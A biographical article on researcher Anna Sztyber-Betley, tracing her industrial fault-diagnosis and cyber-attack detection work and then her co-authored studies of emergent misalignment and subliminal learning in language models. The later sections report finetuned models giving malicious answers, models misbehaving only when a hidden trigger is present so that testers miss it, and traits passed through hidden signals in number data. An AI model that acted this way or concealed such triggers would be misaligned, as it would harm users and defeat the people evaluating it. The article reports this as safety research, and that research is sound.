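# Anna Sztyber-Betley: from industrial fault diagnosis to language-model alignment research

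## Education, doctorate and post at Warsaw University of Technology

Anna Sztyber-Betley is a Polish engineer and mathematician who made her academic career at Warsaw University of Technology. For more than a decade she worked on fault diagnosis, which means detecting failures in industrial plants and identifying which part, such as a valve or tank, has failed. In 2025 she began co-authoring papers on language-model safety and alignment from Truthful AI, Owain Evans's research group.

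A language model, such as GPT-4o, is an AI system trained on text to predict and produce text. Finetuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend, without aiming at harm.

Her engineering papers use older terms, including "residual" and "fault isolation". A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value that a model of the healthy plant predicts. For example, an engineer can calculate the outflow of a water tank from its water level and compare the result with the flow meter reading. Sztyber (2011), in *Problem doboru optymalnego zbioru sensorów na potrzeby diagnostyki* (the problem of choosing an optimal set of sensors for diagnosis), gives a clogged outlet as one possible reason for a difference between the two. Fault isolation means distinguishing between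 possible faults by the pattern of residuals that react to each. Rostek (2017), in *Generalized Metric of Fault Distinguishability for Diagnostics of Industrial Processes*, places isolation between fault detection, which establishes only that a fault is present, and fault identification, which estimates its size and how it develops.

### Degrees and post

The dates of her career come from the author notes in her papers. The note in Kościelny, Syfert and colleagues (2016), *Fault Isolability with Different Forms of the Faults–Symptoms Relation*, lists an MSc in automatic control and robotics in 2010, an MSc in mathematics in 2013 and a PhD in 2015, all from Warsaw University of Technology. By 2016 she was an assistant professor at the university's Institute of Automatic Control and Robotics, part of the Faculty of Mechatronics. She was already a doctoral student and research worker at the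 institute in early 2013, so she finished her mathematics degree during her doctorate.

She held the same post in 2022, according to the note in Kościelny, Bartyś and colleagues (2022), *A Graph Theory–Based Approach to the Description of the Process*. Her stated interests had changed slightly since 2016, when she listed industrial data compression and remote sensing alongside fault diagnosis. In 2022 she listed industrial applications of machine learning. By then she had written or co-written one monograph and 20 papers. She published as Anna Sztyber until 2022 and has published as Anna Sztyber-Betley since 2023.

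Sztyber did much of her diagnosis work with the institute's research working group on the diagnostics of industrial processes. Its leader, Jan Maciej Kościelny, a professor who joined the institute in 1973, co-wrote several of her main papers. In 2017 Kościelny, Michał Syfert and Sztyber edited the proceedings of the Diagnostics of Processes and Systems conference in Sandomierz. The proceedings include *Sensors of Single Faults* (Kościelny and Sztyber, 2017), a paper on measurement in industrial diagnosis.

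### The problem of the thesis

In her doctoral thesis, written in Polish, Sztyber developed a method for choosing the sensors of a diagnostic system from a cause-and-effect graph of the plant. Engineers install sensors mainly to run a process, and there are often too few to tell its faults apart. Adding sensors costs money, and each new sensor can itself fail. In a large plant, a designer cannot try every combination of sensors, because the computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables that a sensor could measure.

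In her 2011 survey, Sztyber judged the existing solutions inadequate. Some researchers already searched graphs of influences between variables, but they treated a fault as detected only when a measured value crossed an alarm limit. She objected that this delays the detection of large faults and can miss small ones. A control loop can also mask a fault. For example, if a tank leaks, the level controller lets in more water and the level looks normal.

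Structural analysis, the main alternative, does use residuals, but it starts from the equations of the plant, or at least from knowledge of which variables occur in which equation. For a single tank these are easy to write down:

- F₁ = f(u)
- dh/dt = F₁ − F₂
- F₂ = c√h

Here u is the valve position, F₁ the inflow, h the level, F₂ the outflow and c a constant. Engineers may not have such equations for a complicated plant that is still being designed. Structural analysis also treats from the start all faults that affect the same equation as indistinguishable. Almost all the solutions she reviewed relied on residuals derived from known formulas, although diagnosticians were by then turning to neural networks and to fuzzy models, which use graded categories such as "rather high".

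Sztyber proposed starting from a graph that Andrzej Ostasz had defined in a 2006 thesis at the same university, so the idea of using such a graph for model-based diagnosis predates her work. *Model based diagnosis using causal graph* (Sztyber, 2013) introduced a new way to find every usable model in a graph, even one with loops, and a looser rule on which inputs a model may have.

### How the graph of a process works

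The graph of a process shows which variables and faults in a plant influence which others. Each process variable, control signal and fault is a vertex, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The arrows do not represent equations, so an engineer who knows only that the valve position affects the inflow can draw that arrow.

The method derives model structures from this graph. A model structure, written M = ⟨o, I⟩, consists of one output variable o and a set of inputs I sufficient to predict it. It does not specify the form of the prediction, which may be an equation, a look-up table or a neural network trained on the plant's measurements. The set of inputs must meet two conditions.

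Each input must have a path of arrows to the output that doesn't pass through any other input. For example, if a model of the tank level already uses the inflow, adding the valve position doesn't improve it, because the valve affects the level only through the inflow.

The inputs must also be complete, meaning that if a variable can reach the output without passing through an input, at least one input must influence that variable. For example, the outflow alone cannot predict the water level, because the level also depends on the inflow, which the outflow does not determine.

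Ostasz had applied a stricter rule, which forbade any path between two inputs of the same model. Sztyber showed the drawback of that rule using a graph of three variables, in which a influences c both directly and through b. Ostasz's rule allows only a model of c that uses a alone, and faults acting on either b or c disturb it. Sztyber's rule also allows a model that uses both a and b, which only the fault acting on c disturbs. An engineer with both models can tell the two faults apart.

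Loops complicate the search. In a tank, for example, the level affects the outflow and the outflow affects the level, so neither comes first. Sztyber's algorithm merges each group of variables that influence one another into a single vertex. This removes the loops, so the vertices can be ordered with causes before effects. For each vertex in that order, the algorithm takes the direct causes as the first set of inputs, then generates further sets by replacing an input with the inputs of models already found for it. It drops structures that contain unmeasured variables or inputs without an influence of their own. Finally, it expands the merged vertices and adds models in which one variable in a loop helps to predict another.

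A fault disturbs a model if the graph contains a path from the fault to the output that avoids all of the model's inputs. If every path passes through a measured input, that input carries the fault's effect into the prediction, so prediction and measurement change together and the residual stays near zero. A model also reacts to the failure of any sensor it uses, whether for an input or for the output.

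A fault is detectable if it disturbs at least one model. Two detectable faults are distinguishable if at least one model reacts to only one of them.

### The single tank

The worked example in the 2013 paper is a tank with a control valve on its inlet. It has six variables: the controller's output, the signal received at the valve, the valve position, the inflow, the level and the outflow. Arrows link them in that order, with one more from the outflow back to the level. The example leaves out the feedback from the level to the controller.

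Four faults can affect the plant. A control-circuit fault distorts the signal received at the valve, a valve fault changes the valve position, a leak lowers the level, and a clogged outlet reduces the outflow. Sensors measure the valve position, inflow, level and outflow. The controller's output needs no sensor because the control system generates it.

The algorithm merges the level with the outflow, later separates them again, and produces 13 models: one for the valve position, two for the inflow, six for the level and four for the outflow. The table, which omits sensor faults, lists four of them, followed by two that would need an additional sensor.

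| Predicted variable | Inputs | Plant faults that disturb the model | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve position | Controller output | Control circuit, valve | Original set |
| Level | Valve position | Leak, clogged outlet | Original set |
| Level | Valve position, outflow | Leak | Original set |
| Outflow | Level | Clogged outlet | Original set |
| Received signal | Controller output | Control circuit | Received signal added |
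| Valve position | Received signal | Valve | Received signal added |

For example, when the tank leaks, the level drops and the outflow drops with it. A model that calculates the outflow from the measured level predicts the lower outflow correctly, so it produces no residual. But a model that calculates the level from the valve position and the outflow predicts more water than the tank holds, and the resulting residual reveals the leak.

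All four plant faults are detectable with the original sensors. However, the control-circuit fault and the valve fault affect the same five models, those that use the controller's output, so Sztyber concluded that the system cannot distinguish between them.

Extending this example leads to the problem of her thesis. Suppose a new sensor measures the signal received at the valve. A model that predicts this signal from the controller's output reacts to a control-circuit fault but not to a valve fault. A model that predicts the valve position from the received signal does the reverse, so the two faults can now be distinguished. A failure of the new sensor would disturb both models at once, which neither of the other two faults does.

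Four of the five sensors are enough for this, because the inflow meter is unnecessary once the received signal is available. The last four models in the table use only the received signal, the valve position, the level and the outflow, and each reacts to exactly one plant fault. The received signal is necessary in any arrangement. Without it, a control-circuit fault and a valve fault always disturb the same models, because both reach the other variables through the valve position.

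Sztyber returned to sensor choice in a 2017 conference paper. As Kościelny and colleagues describe its method, the designer specifies which faults the system must detect and which pairs it must distinguish, and the method selects a set of sensors that meets the specification. The method considers only one fault at a time. Rostek, a co-author of the 2016 paper, approached the same problem differently, using a numerical score for how well a system separates its faults and integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the best sensors.

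Sztyber acknowledged that results of this kind are an "optimistic prognosis". The graph records that a leak affects the level, but not by how much. If the leak is small, the level sensor is noisy or the process is subject to large disturbances, a model that looks good on the graph may be useless in the plant. Negative results are more likely to hold in practice. If two faults disturb exactly the same models, more accurate sensors of the same quantities will not change which residuals react, though the size, sign or timing of the residuals may still help distinguish the faults.

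### From a method to a framework

Sztyber, Ostasz and Kościelny (2015) gave a fuller account of the graph in *Graph of a Process*, published in a journal of the IEEE, the international engineering association. They formally defined the graph and showed that engineers can construct it from process diagrams and expert knowledge, without a mathematical model. Models for fault detection can then be built automatically from process measurements. They moved from one tank to a three-tank system and compared their method in detail with other approaches that use qualitative models. They also covered a distillation column, a more realistic test of whether such a graph stays manageable.

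Adding a sensor is not always possible or worth the money. The 2016 paper by Kościelny and colleagues, with Sztyber as one of four authors, asked how much more a designer can get out of the residuals already available. The example is a pair of connected tanks with three measurements (the inflow F and the levels L₁ and L₂) and seven faults: a clog between the tanks, a clog at the outlet of the second tank, a leak in each tank and a failure of each sensor. The residuals are water balances:

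- r₁ = F − Q₁₂ − A₁·dL₁/dt for the first tank
- r₂ = Q₁₂ − Q₂ − A₂·dL₂/dt for the second tank
- r₃ = r₁ + r₂ for both together

Q₁₂ is the flow between the tanks and Q₂ is the flow out of the second tank, both calculated from the levels. A₁ and A₂ are the surface areas. The flow between the tanks cancels out in the sum, so a clog between them disturbs r₁ and r₂ but not r₃.

The three residuals, each classed only as "disturbed" or "undisturbed", separate the example's seven faults into only four groups, although they could in principle separate all seven (2³ − 1 = 7). Only the clog between the tanks has a unique pattern. The other six faults form indistinguishable pairs: the outlet clog and a leak in the second tank, a leak in the first tank and a faulty inflow sensor, and faults in the two level sensors.

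The signs of the residuals distinguish an outlet clog, which pushes r₂ and r₃ up, from a leak in the second tank, which pushes them down. They distinguish a faulty inflow sensor from a leak in the first tank only if the sensor reads too high, because a sensor that reads too low produces the same signs as the leak. Signs don't distinguish faults in the two level sensors, but the order in which the residuals change does. If the second tank responds more slowly than the first, a fault in the first level sensor disturbs r₁ before r₂, and a fault in the second disturbs r₂ before r₁.

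Working out the order from equations requires a model of how each fault affects the plant, which engineers seldom have. They can sometimes read the order directly from the graph of the process, and in other cases expert knowledge can supply it. The 2016 paper gives formal definitions for combining such partial knowledge of the order with the signs of the residuals.

By 2022 the group had combined these pieces into one framework. Kościelny and colleagues kept the two conditions on a model structure from the 2015 paper and added a plus or minus sign to the arrows of the process graph to show the direction of each influence. They joined this graph to a second one that shows which variables each test in the diagnostic system uses, which faults it reacts to, and with what sign. The framework also uses the order of symptoms where it is known, and it covers both single faults and several simultaneous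 ones.

The four authors' main argument for this design is that many diagnostic methods learn to recognise a fault from recordings of earlier occurrences, which are practically unavailable in industry. There are very many possible faults, each is rare, and a plant is often one of a kind, so experience from one installation does not transfer easily to the next. A diagnostic system must also recognise a fault the first time it happens. Their framework therefore needs measurements only from normal operation. It takes its knowledge of faults from a graph drawn by experts, so a diagnosis can be no better than that graph.

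The framework's developers compare it with two established schools of diagnosis, one from automatic control and one from artificial intelligence, and conclude that theirs is more comprehensive and more useful for complex plants. This is their own judgement, based largely on comparing properties such as the types of model each approach accepts. For evidence that the framework separates faults better, they refer to case studies in the group's earlier papers. One advantage they name is that a fault in the graph can also be an unwanted chemical reaction, a shortage of raw material or a cyber-attack, as well as a broken component.

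## Detecting cyber-attacks on industrial controllers with machine learning

Experts draw the graph of a process by hand, but a computer can learn models of the process from measurements. Several of Sztyber's papers from 2018 onwards are about such learned models. One was on detecting compressor faults with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on recorded data. It appeared in *Proceedings of the 29th International Workshop on Principles of Diagnosis*, which Travé-Massuyès and Sztyber (2018) edited for a meeting in Warsaw that August. A 2019 paper was on running such models on a small embedded computer.

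She also applied machine learning to a card game. *Predicting winrate of hearthstone decks using their archetypes* (Sztyber, Betley and Witkowski, 2018) describes their entry in a data-mining competition on Hearthstone, an online game in which players build their decks in advance. Contestants had to predict how often a deck would win. The team grouped decks by the number of cards they shared and noticed that a deck popular with human players could represent each group. They described every deck by the quality and types of its cards and by how it differed from the popular one. They then trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the outcome of a game between two decks. Vu, Ruta and colleagues won the competition and described their models in *Predicting win-rates of hearthstone decks*. Her Hearthstone paper was an early collaboration with Jan Betley, who later co-authored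 language-model safety research with her.

### Why an attack can look like a fault

A control loop has three main signals. The setpoint (SP) is the value the operator wants, such as a steam temperature. The process value (PV) is the measured temperature. The control signal (CV) is the controller's output, such as a command to a valve. The controller computes CV from the control error, e = SP − PV.

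An attacker who gets into an industrial control system can falsify its signals or alter the controller itself. The consequences can resemble an ordinary breakdown. Steam, for example, overheats in the same way whether a valve has jammed or an intruder has locked it. In *Controller Cyber-Attack Detection and Isolation* (2023), Sztyber-Betley, Syfert and colleagues therefore divide an attack into single steps, which they call "cybernetic faults", and look for each step the way an engineer looks for a broken part. Detecting any one step is enough to detect the attack.

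Existing defences did not fully protect the controller. Fault diagnosis traditionally covered sensors, actuators (such as valves) and process equipment, but left the control algorithm to the controller's own diagnostic software. Network monitoring looks for unusual traffic and does not catch every intrusion. The 2023 paper, with Sztyber-Betley as first of four authors, proposes monitoring how the controller behaves. It extends *Controller Modelling as a Tool for Cyber-Attacks Detection*, a September 2022 conference paper by Sztyber, Górecka and colleagues, by adding measures of how well the control loop performs and a way of telling attacks apart.

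Like the group's 2022 diagnosis framework, the method needs only data from normal operation, here the three signals. A healthy controller always applies the same rule, but attackers have a practically unlimited choice of scenarios, so a detector trained on examples of attacks could easily miss a new one. The method also needs no equations for the process, because it models the controller and not the plant.

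### Modelling the controller

The controllers in the case study are PI (proportional-integral) controllers, which respond both to the current error and to errors that persist. Between one sample and the next, such a controller changes its output by

ΔCV(k) = k_p · [e(k) − e(k−1) + (T_s/T_i) · e(k−1)]

Here k is the sample number and T_s the time between samples. The gain k_p determines how strongly the controller reacts, and the integral time T_i how quickly it works off a lasting error. Since the formula is linear in the two errors, ordinary regression can recover both settings from recorded data. If the fitted model is ΔCV(k) = a₁e(k) + a₂e(k−1), then

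- k_p = a₁
- T_i = T_s / (a₂/k_p + 1)

Sztyber-Betley and her co-authors fit one copy of this model to normal data and leave it unchanged. Its residual, the predicted change in the control signal minus the actual change, grows if the controller stops following its old rule. They continually refit a second copy on recent data to estimate the controller's current settings. When a simulated attack reversed a controller by changing its gain from 6 to −6, the estimated gain moved to −5.56.

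The linear model fails when the control signal saturates, meaning that it reaches the end of its range and can no longer follow the formula. The method therefore also uses a neural network, which takes the control signal as an additional input. The network can handle saturation and other types of controller, but it doesn't estimate the settings. The detector averages the two models' residuals after putting them on a common scale.

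### From indicators to a diagnosis

A controller can follow its rule perfectly while the loop performs badly, so the method also needs performance indicators. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues chose simple indicators: the average size of the control error, how much and how often the control signal moves, and the share of time the signal spends below 10% or above 90% of its range. They also tried the Harris index, an established measure related to the best theoretically achievable control. It performed adequately, but its values were harder to interpret.

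The program squares each residual, averages it over a moving window and rescales the result by its mean and spread in normal operation. An alarm starts when the rescaled value crosses a threshold. The program processes the other indicators similarly and merges related ones, leaving seven alarms. Every threshold and window length is based only on data from normal operation.

Naming the type of attack takes expert knowledge as well. The authors drew up a table of the alarms they expected from each type, in which 1 means an alarm:

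| Alarm | Controller disabled or reversed | Controller settings changed | False measurement or setpoint | Actuator or its command altered | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller model error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in estimated gain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in estimated integral time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in control-signal variability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Large control error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
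| Saturation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unstable estimates of settings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The diagnosis is the column that agrees with the most alarms. When all seven alarms are available, one false alarm can't change the diagnosis, because the "normal" column still matches the other six. In one loop, the saturation alarm was on for 4% of normal operation, but only 0.42% of the diagnoses were wrong.

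False measurements produce a distinctive pattern. The controller responds correctly to numbers that differ from the recorded ones, so the controller model fits badly and the estimated settings fluctuate. An altered actuator doesn't affect the controller model and looks like a change in the process. A valve that jams through wear should look the same as an altered actuator, so these alarms alone can't show whether there was an attack.

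### Attacks on a simulated superheater

Tests of the method used a simulation of two stages of a boiler's steam line, based on data from a real boiler at a paper company. In each stage, a cooler sprays water into the steam before a superheater heats it. The temperature after the superheater is normally 492 °C in the first stage and 540 °C in the second. A main controller regulates this temperature by setting a target for an auxiliary controller, which operates the water valve. The two stages have four control loops in all.

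Sztyber-Betley and colleagues simulated 27 attack scenarios and reported on ten, five of them aimed directly at controllers. The table combines similar scenarios. Detection is the percentage of diagnoses other than "normal" in each affected loop, shown as a range from the loop with the lowest percentage to the loop with the highest.

| Simulated attack | Detection | Most frequent diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
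| Controller switched to manual | 99.0–99.5% | Correct |
| Controller action reversed | 99.3% | Correct |
| Controller settings changed | 98.2–99.3% | Correct |
| Setpoint frozen | 36.5–57.9% | Normal |
| Old control signals replayed | 71.4–98.6% | Controller disabled or reversed |
| Measured temperatures falsified | 93.9–99.9% | Correct in three of four loops |
| Valve locked in position | 96.0–96.8% | Correct |
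| Valve openings shifted | 7.6–11.1% | Normal |

For attacks on controllers, detection in the affected loops averaged 99.09%. Across all four loops, including untargeted ones, 85.05% of diagnoses were correct. The main error was almost continuous false alarms in an auxiliary loop when the attack had disabled the main controller above it. An operator would know that something was wrong in that stage but might inspect the wrong controller first.

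False diagnoses made up 0.48% of normal operation on average. That is low for one loop, but the paper cites a range of 30 to 2,000 supervised loops at large plants. At the same rate, a plant with 200 loops would have, on average, about one loop showing a false alarm at any given moment.

### Missed attacks and other limits

The method did not detect the shifted valves. The controllers compensated by changing their commands, which kept the temperatures under control, and the controller models still fitted. Only the saturation alarm rose slightly. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues concluded that the method can't detect this kind of attack without additional models of the process. The tank in the 2013 paper had a suitable model, which predicted the valve position from the controller's output.

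The frozen-setpoint attack was only partly detected. It causes no symptoms until the operator's setpoint differs from the frozen value. The paper counts the attack as detected in both affected loops, but for one of them it considers only the period in which the setpoint changes. Over the whole attack, that loop was in alarm 36.5% of the time, below the paper's own criterion of 50%.

An attack was harder to locate when it changed the whole process. Locking the valve in the first of the two stages also set off alarms for both loops in the second stage for more than 90% of the time.

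The researchers then varied the size of one attack that made the settings of two controllers more aggressive. At half the original change, detection stayed above 99% in both loops. At a quarter, it fell to 46% in the auxiliary loop and 71% in the main one. At one and a half times the original change, the system still detected the attack but often classed it as a disabled controller. The researchers consider this diagnosis acceptable because such extreme settings prevent effective control.

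The researchers acknowledge that indicators averaged over a window respond with a delay, and that a lasting change in operating conditions may require new models and thresholds. All the evidence comes from a simplified simulation, linearised around one operating point. They see little chance of testing attacks in a working plant, because no management would accept the risk, so they propose more simulation followed by a pilot installation. They also based the table of expected alarms on the same scenarios they used for testing, so the diagnosis figures are better evidence of how the method performs on similar attacks than on unforeseen ones. Other researchers can check the method against *Cyber-attack scenarios for super-heaters system* (2023), the public dataset that accompanies the paper.

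### Faults and attacks in one system

The 2023 tests included attacks but no ordinary faults, so they could not show whether the method can distinguish them. Syfert, Wnuk and colleagues studied this problem in *The Model of Ongoing Diagnosis of Process Faults* (2024), using a simulator of the same two stages. Sztyber-Betley was the third of four authors. Their method monitors the control loops using indicators and controller models from the 2022 and 2023 papers, and she was first author of both.

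The new system adds ten models of the process, some linear and some neural, each predicting one measured quantity from others. Two of them predict valve positions from control signals. A table links the ten residuals to 16 possible faults in sensors, signal paths, valves and superheaters. Three pairs of faults cannot be told apart by their residuals. The system also receives fault reports from the plant's control equipment and warnings from network monitoring.

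It identifies attacks largely by elimination. If a control loop raises an alarm, the system checks the process models:

- If their residuals match a known fault, it diagnoses that fault.
- If they show no disturbance, it signals an attack.
- If they show a disturbance that matches no known fault, it also signals an attack.

A warning from network monitoring always triggers the attack signal. With this logic, the system could misclassify an ordinary fault as an attack if the fault was missing from the table and upset a control loop. It could also misclassify an attack that imitated a listed fault as that fault until network monitoring detected the intruder.

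Syfert and colleagues tested eight attacks and six faults, each over 24 hours of simulated operation. They report that their system made practically no false detections, correctly detected attacks at least 80% of the time and correctly isolated faults at least 95% of the time. Detection usually took less than five minutes. The paper doesn't give figures for each scenario, so readers can't tell whether the added process models solved the problem of the shifted valves.

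In three of the eight attacks, the system detected an abnormal state fairly quickly but took about two hours to attribute it to an attack. These attacks had little effect on the process and closely resembled ordinary damage. The process data alone did not distinguish them from faults, and the system signalled an attack only after a warning from network monitoring.

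## The move into language-model safety research

In January 2025, the year after the paper on telling faults from attacks, Sztyber-Betley co-authored a study of language models from Truthful AI. Owain Evans moved from the University of Oxford to Berkeley, California, in 2022 to start this non-profit research group, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The group studies deception by AI systems and how much language models can report about themselves.

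### Models that describe their own habits

The January paper, *Tell me about yourself*, is the earliest on Evans's publication list to name her, as fourth of six authors. It is about behavioural self-awareness, a model's ability to describe a habit it acquired in finetuning even though no training example described the habit.

In one experiment, the researchers finetuned models such as GPT-4o on examples of risky decisions, like taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. Both options are worth $50 on average, so choosing the gamble shows only a preference for risk. The examples did not contain words like "risk". When the researchers then asked the model to describe itself, its answer described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

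The researchers repeated the test with a model they had finetuned to write insecure code, meaning code that hackers can exploit. When they asked the model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15, which was fair because it did write insecure code. They then asked it to rate its own alignment, and it answered 40. The training examples did not mention alignment or human values.

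### An accidental finding

Evans told Quanta Magazine that the low score made the team suspect the model really was misaligned. Betley mentioned it to Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused. The researchers then asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, and got the answers that made the work famous. The model recommended taking expired medicine, suggested that a woman tired of her husband have him killed, and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

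Sztyber-Betley gives the same order of events in Warsaw University of Technology's *Our researcher contributes as co author to two publications in Nature*. The team was checking whether models correctly reported their insecure code, noticed that the models also reported low alignment with human values, and investigated further.

The researchers gave the name "emergent misalignment" to broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is finetuned on one narrow harmful task. They released a first paper in February 2025 and presented it that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In January 2026, *Nature* published an extended study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

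### The core experiment

The training set consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also sets the copy's permissions so that anyone with an account on the computer can read, alter or run it. No comment in the code points out the flaw, and the requests never mention security.

After finetuning on this set, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. To test for wider effects, the researchers sampled many answers to each of eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An unmodified GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar automatic check removed incoherent answers.

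The finetuned model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers had selected these questions, however, and on a larger set the rate was 5.9%. The same question could produce a harmless reply on one attempt and a malicious one on the next. Betley and colleagues also acknowledge that a language-model judge may miss some of the complexity of misaligned behaviour.

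The finetuned model also did worse than the comparison models on Machiavelli, which measures ethical violations in social decisions, and on TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common human falsehoods. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% on the selected questions in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o.

### What the controls suggest

The insecure code might not have been the cause. Any finetuning on code could have damaged the model, or the training could simply have removed its safeguards. The researchers therefore trained three kinds of comparison model:

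- The first learned from secure code. It showed no comparable misalignment, so training on code is not enough.
- The second learned from the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. It showed no comparable misalignment either.
- The third was a "jailbroken" model, which learned to comply with harmful requests. It complied with them but did not turn malicious in response to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model did the reverse and still refused most harmful requests, as it had refused the napalm recipe.

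The second comparison is the most informative because the code was the same and only the request changed. An assistant is helping when it gives flawed code to a teacher who asks for it, but doing harm when it slips the same code to an unsuspecting beginner. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent implied by the examples as well as to their content. They present this as a hypothesis because the experiment changes the wording of the request and cannot observe intent directly.

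The team also trained models to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger, such as a certain word. These models gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. A developer who tested such a model without knowing the trigger could easily conclude that it was safe.

### Numbers, timing and base models

The *Nature* article extends the evidence in three ways, one of which is a training set without code. To create it, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and finetuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting sequences, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 were frequent.

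These models also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question resembled the training examples in format. Models trained on numbers generated without the evil instruction showed almost no misalignment. Format also affected the models trained on insecure code. When the researchers required answers as Python code, misalignment rose in all of them, including some that had seemed unaffected.

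The second addition examines whether a model learns to write insecure code before it becomes broadly misaligned, in which case a developer could stop the training in between. The team finetuned copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba Cloud model with downloadable weights, on secure or insecure code and tested them every ten training steps.

Harmful answers are rare early in training, so counting them reveals little. The researchers therefore also measured the probability the model assigned to a harmful choice, even when that probability was low. The ICML slides for *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, show two versions of this test. In one, the model chooses by letter between AI helping humanity and AI taking over. In the other, it continues a sentence that asks the user either to "torture" or to "convince" its enemies.

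After about 40 training steps, the probability of harmful choices kept rising in the models trained on insecure code and levelled off or fell in the others. The two groups had begun to code differently before then, and the insecure-code models kept getting better at their task after step 40. Stopping there would limit the misalignment but leave the task only partly learned, so Betley and colleagues conclude that early stopping is not a simple remedy. They call coding skill and misalignment "closely intertwined" in one passage but "not tightly coupled" in another.

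The third addition answers the objection that safety training may make the effect possible. Training a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid harm may teach it in detail what bad behaviour looks like, which later finetuning can bring out. If so, a base model, which has learned only to predict text, should not show the effect.

The team tested this with the base version of the same Qwen model. After finetuning on code, it answered every question with code, so the researchers embedded their questions in a programming task about a small web application. Base models trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, while those trained on secure code did not. Safety training is therefore not necessary for emergent misalignment.

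The ICML slides give misalignment rates for base models in two conversation formats. When the model was presented as an assistant, 58.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 2.6% after training on secure code. When it was labelled as a second user, the rates were 5.6% and 1.6%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the assistant role, even in a model never trained as a chatbot.

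The exact rates of emergent misalignment in base models are uncertain because an answer in code can be both insecure and malicious, such as a web page that displays "join my cult", and only malice beyond the insecure code should count. In the web application tests, the researchers set a stricter coherence threshold and checked by hand that the remaining answers usually contained more than insecure code.

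### Explanations and objections

In a 2025 talk called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans offered a tentative explanation. An aligned assistant is unlikely to write undisclosed security flaws, and a malicious one is more likely to, so making the assistant slightly more malicious at each training step improves the model's fit to the examples. The model would only need to be malicious when writing code, but no example rewards it for staying good elsewhere.

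This explains why nothing prevents the general change, but not why the model doesn't learn only the narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) address that question in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. They found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient, so training tends towards broad misalignment. They also report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

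Betley and colleagues report that researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model and identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger with training on insecure code and then becomes active in unrelated conversations. The OpenAI researchers also found that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure to produce the effect, and that a little further training on harmless examples reduced it considerably.

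A separate objection is that such experiments may not apply well to ordinary AI development. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and six co-authors (2025) argue that models finetuned on one narrow subject may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training, and they name emergent misalignment among the research areas concerned. This objection makes the reported percentages a poor guide to commercial systems, though it does not cast doubt on whether the effect occurs.

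Betley and colleagues also concede that their evaluations may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice. Praising dictators in answer to a dinner-party question does not show that a model would pursue a harmful plan. They still consider the result important for safety because companies often finetune models on narrow tasks and an attacker could plant harmful examples in the training data.

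### Hidden signals in training data

Sztyber-Betley also co-wrote *Subliminal Learning*, which Truthful AI and its collaborators released in July 2025. *Nature* published it on 15 April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The study concerns distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model, often to make a cheaper system.

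In the main example described in Warsaw University of Technology's *Another article by Sztyber Betley, PhD, in Nature*, researchers gave GPT-4.1, the "teacher" model, a preference for an animal, such as the owl, and had it generate data made up only of numbers. They removed all visible traces of the preference and trained a second "student" model on what remained. The student named the teacher's favourite animal in more than 60% of cases, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the training data was code.

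Misalignment spread in the same way. Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026) reports that student models trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher produced harmful outputs, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. Transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. The researchers do not fully understand the mechanism, and they caution that a favourite animal, one of the traits they studied, is a very simple one.

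This result makes the earlier experiment with evil numbers harder to interpret, because there too GPT-4o both generated the data and learned from it. The misalignment may have come from the obvious meaning of 666 and 911, from hidden signals of the kind found in the later study, or from both. Comparing them with numbers from a harmless GPT-4o cannot show which, because those numbers had neither the obvious meaning nor the hidden signals.

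Sztyber-Betley described another project, about unexpected generalisation without any harmful training data, in an interview with the Polish Press Agency (Science in Poland, *Advanced AI models can develop hidden ‘toxic’ behaviour, researcher warns*). The team taught a model the bird names in *Birds of America*, a 19th-century book, without at first realising that the book's language was outdated. The model then answered other questions as if it were still the 19th century. It named the telegraph as a recent invention and denied that women could vote in Texas. The team also trained a model on nothing but names of dishes from Israel, and its answers then showed a more pro-Israeli attitude.

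### Her credited role and affiliation

The contribution statement in the *Nature* article on emergent misalignment is the clearest record of her part in this research. It credits Betley and Sztyber-Betley with the initial finding. It also lists her among the five people who created the datasets, trained the models, developed the evaluations and ran the experiments, and among the four who did most of the writing. Evans supervised the project.

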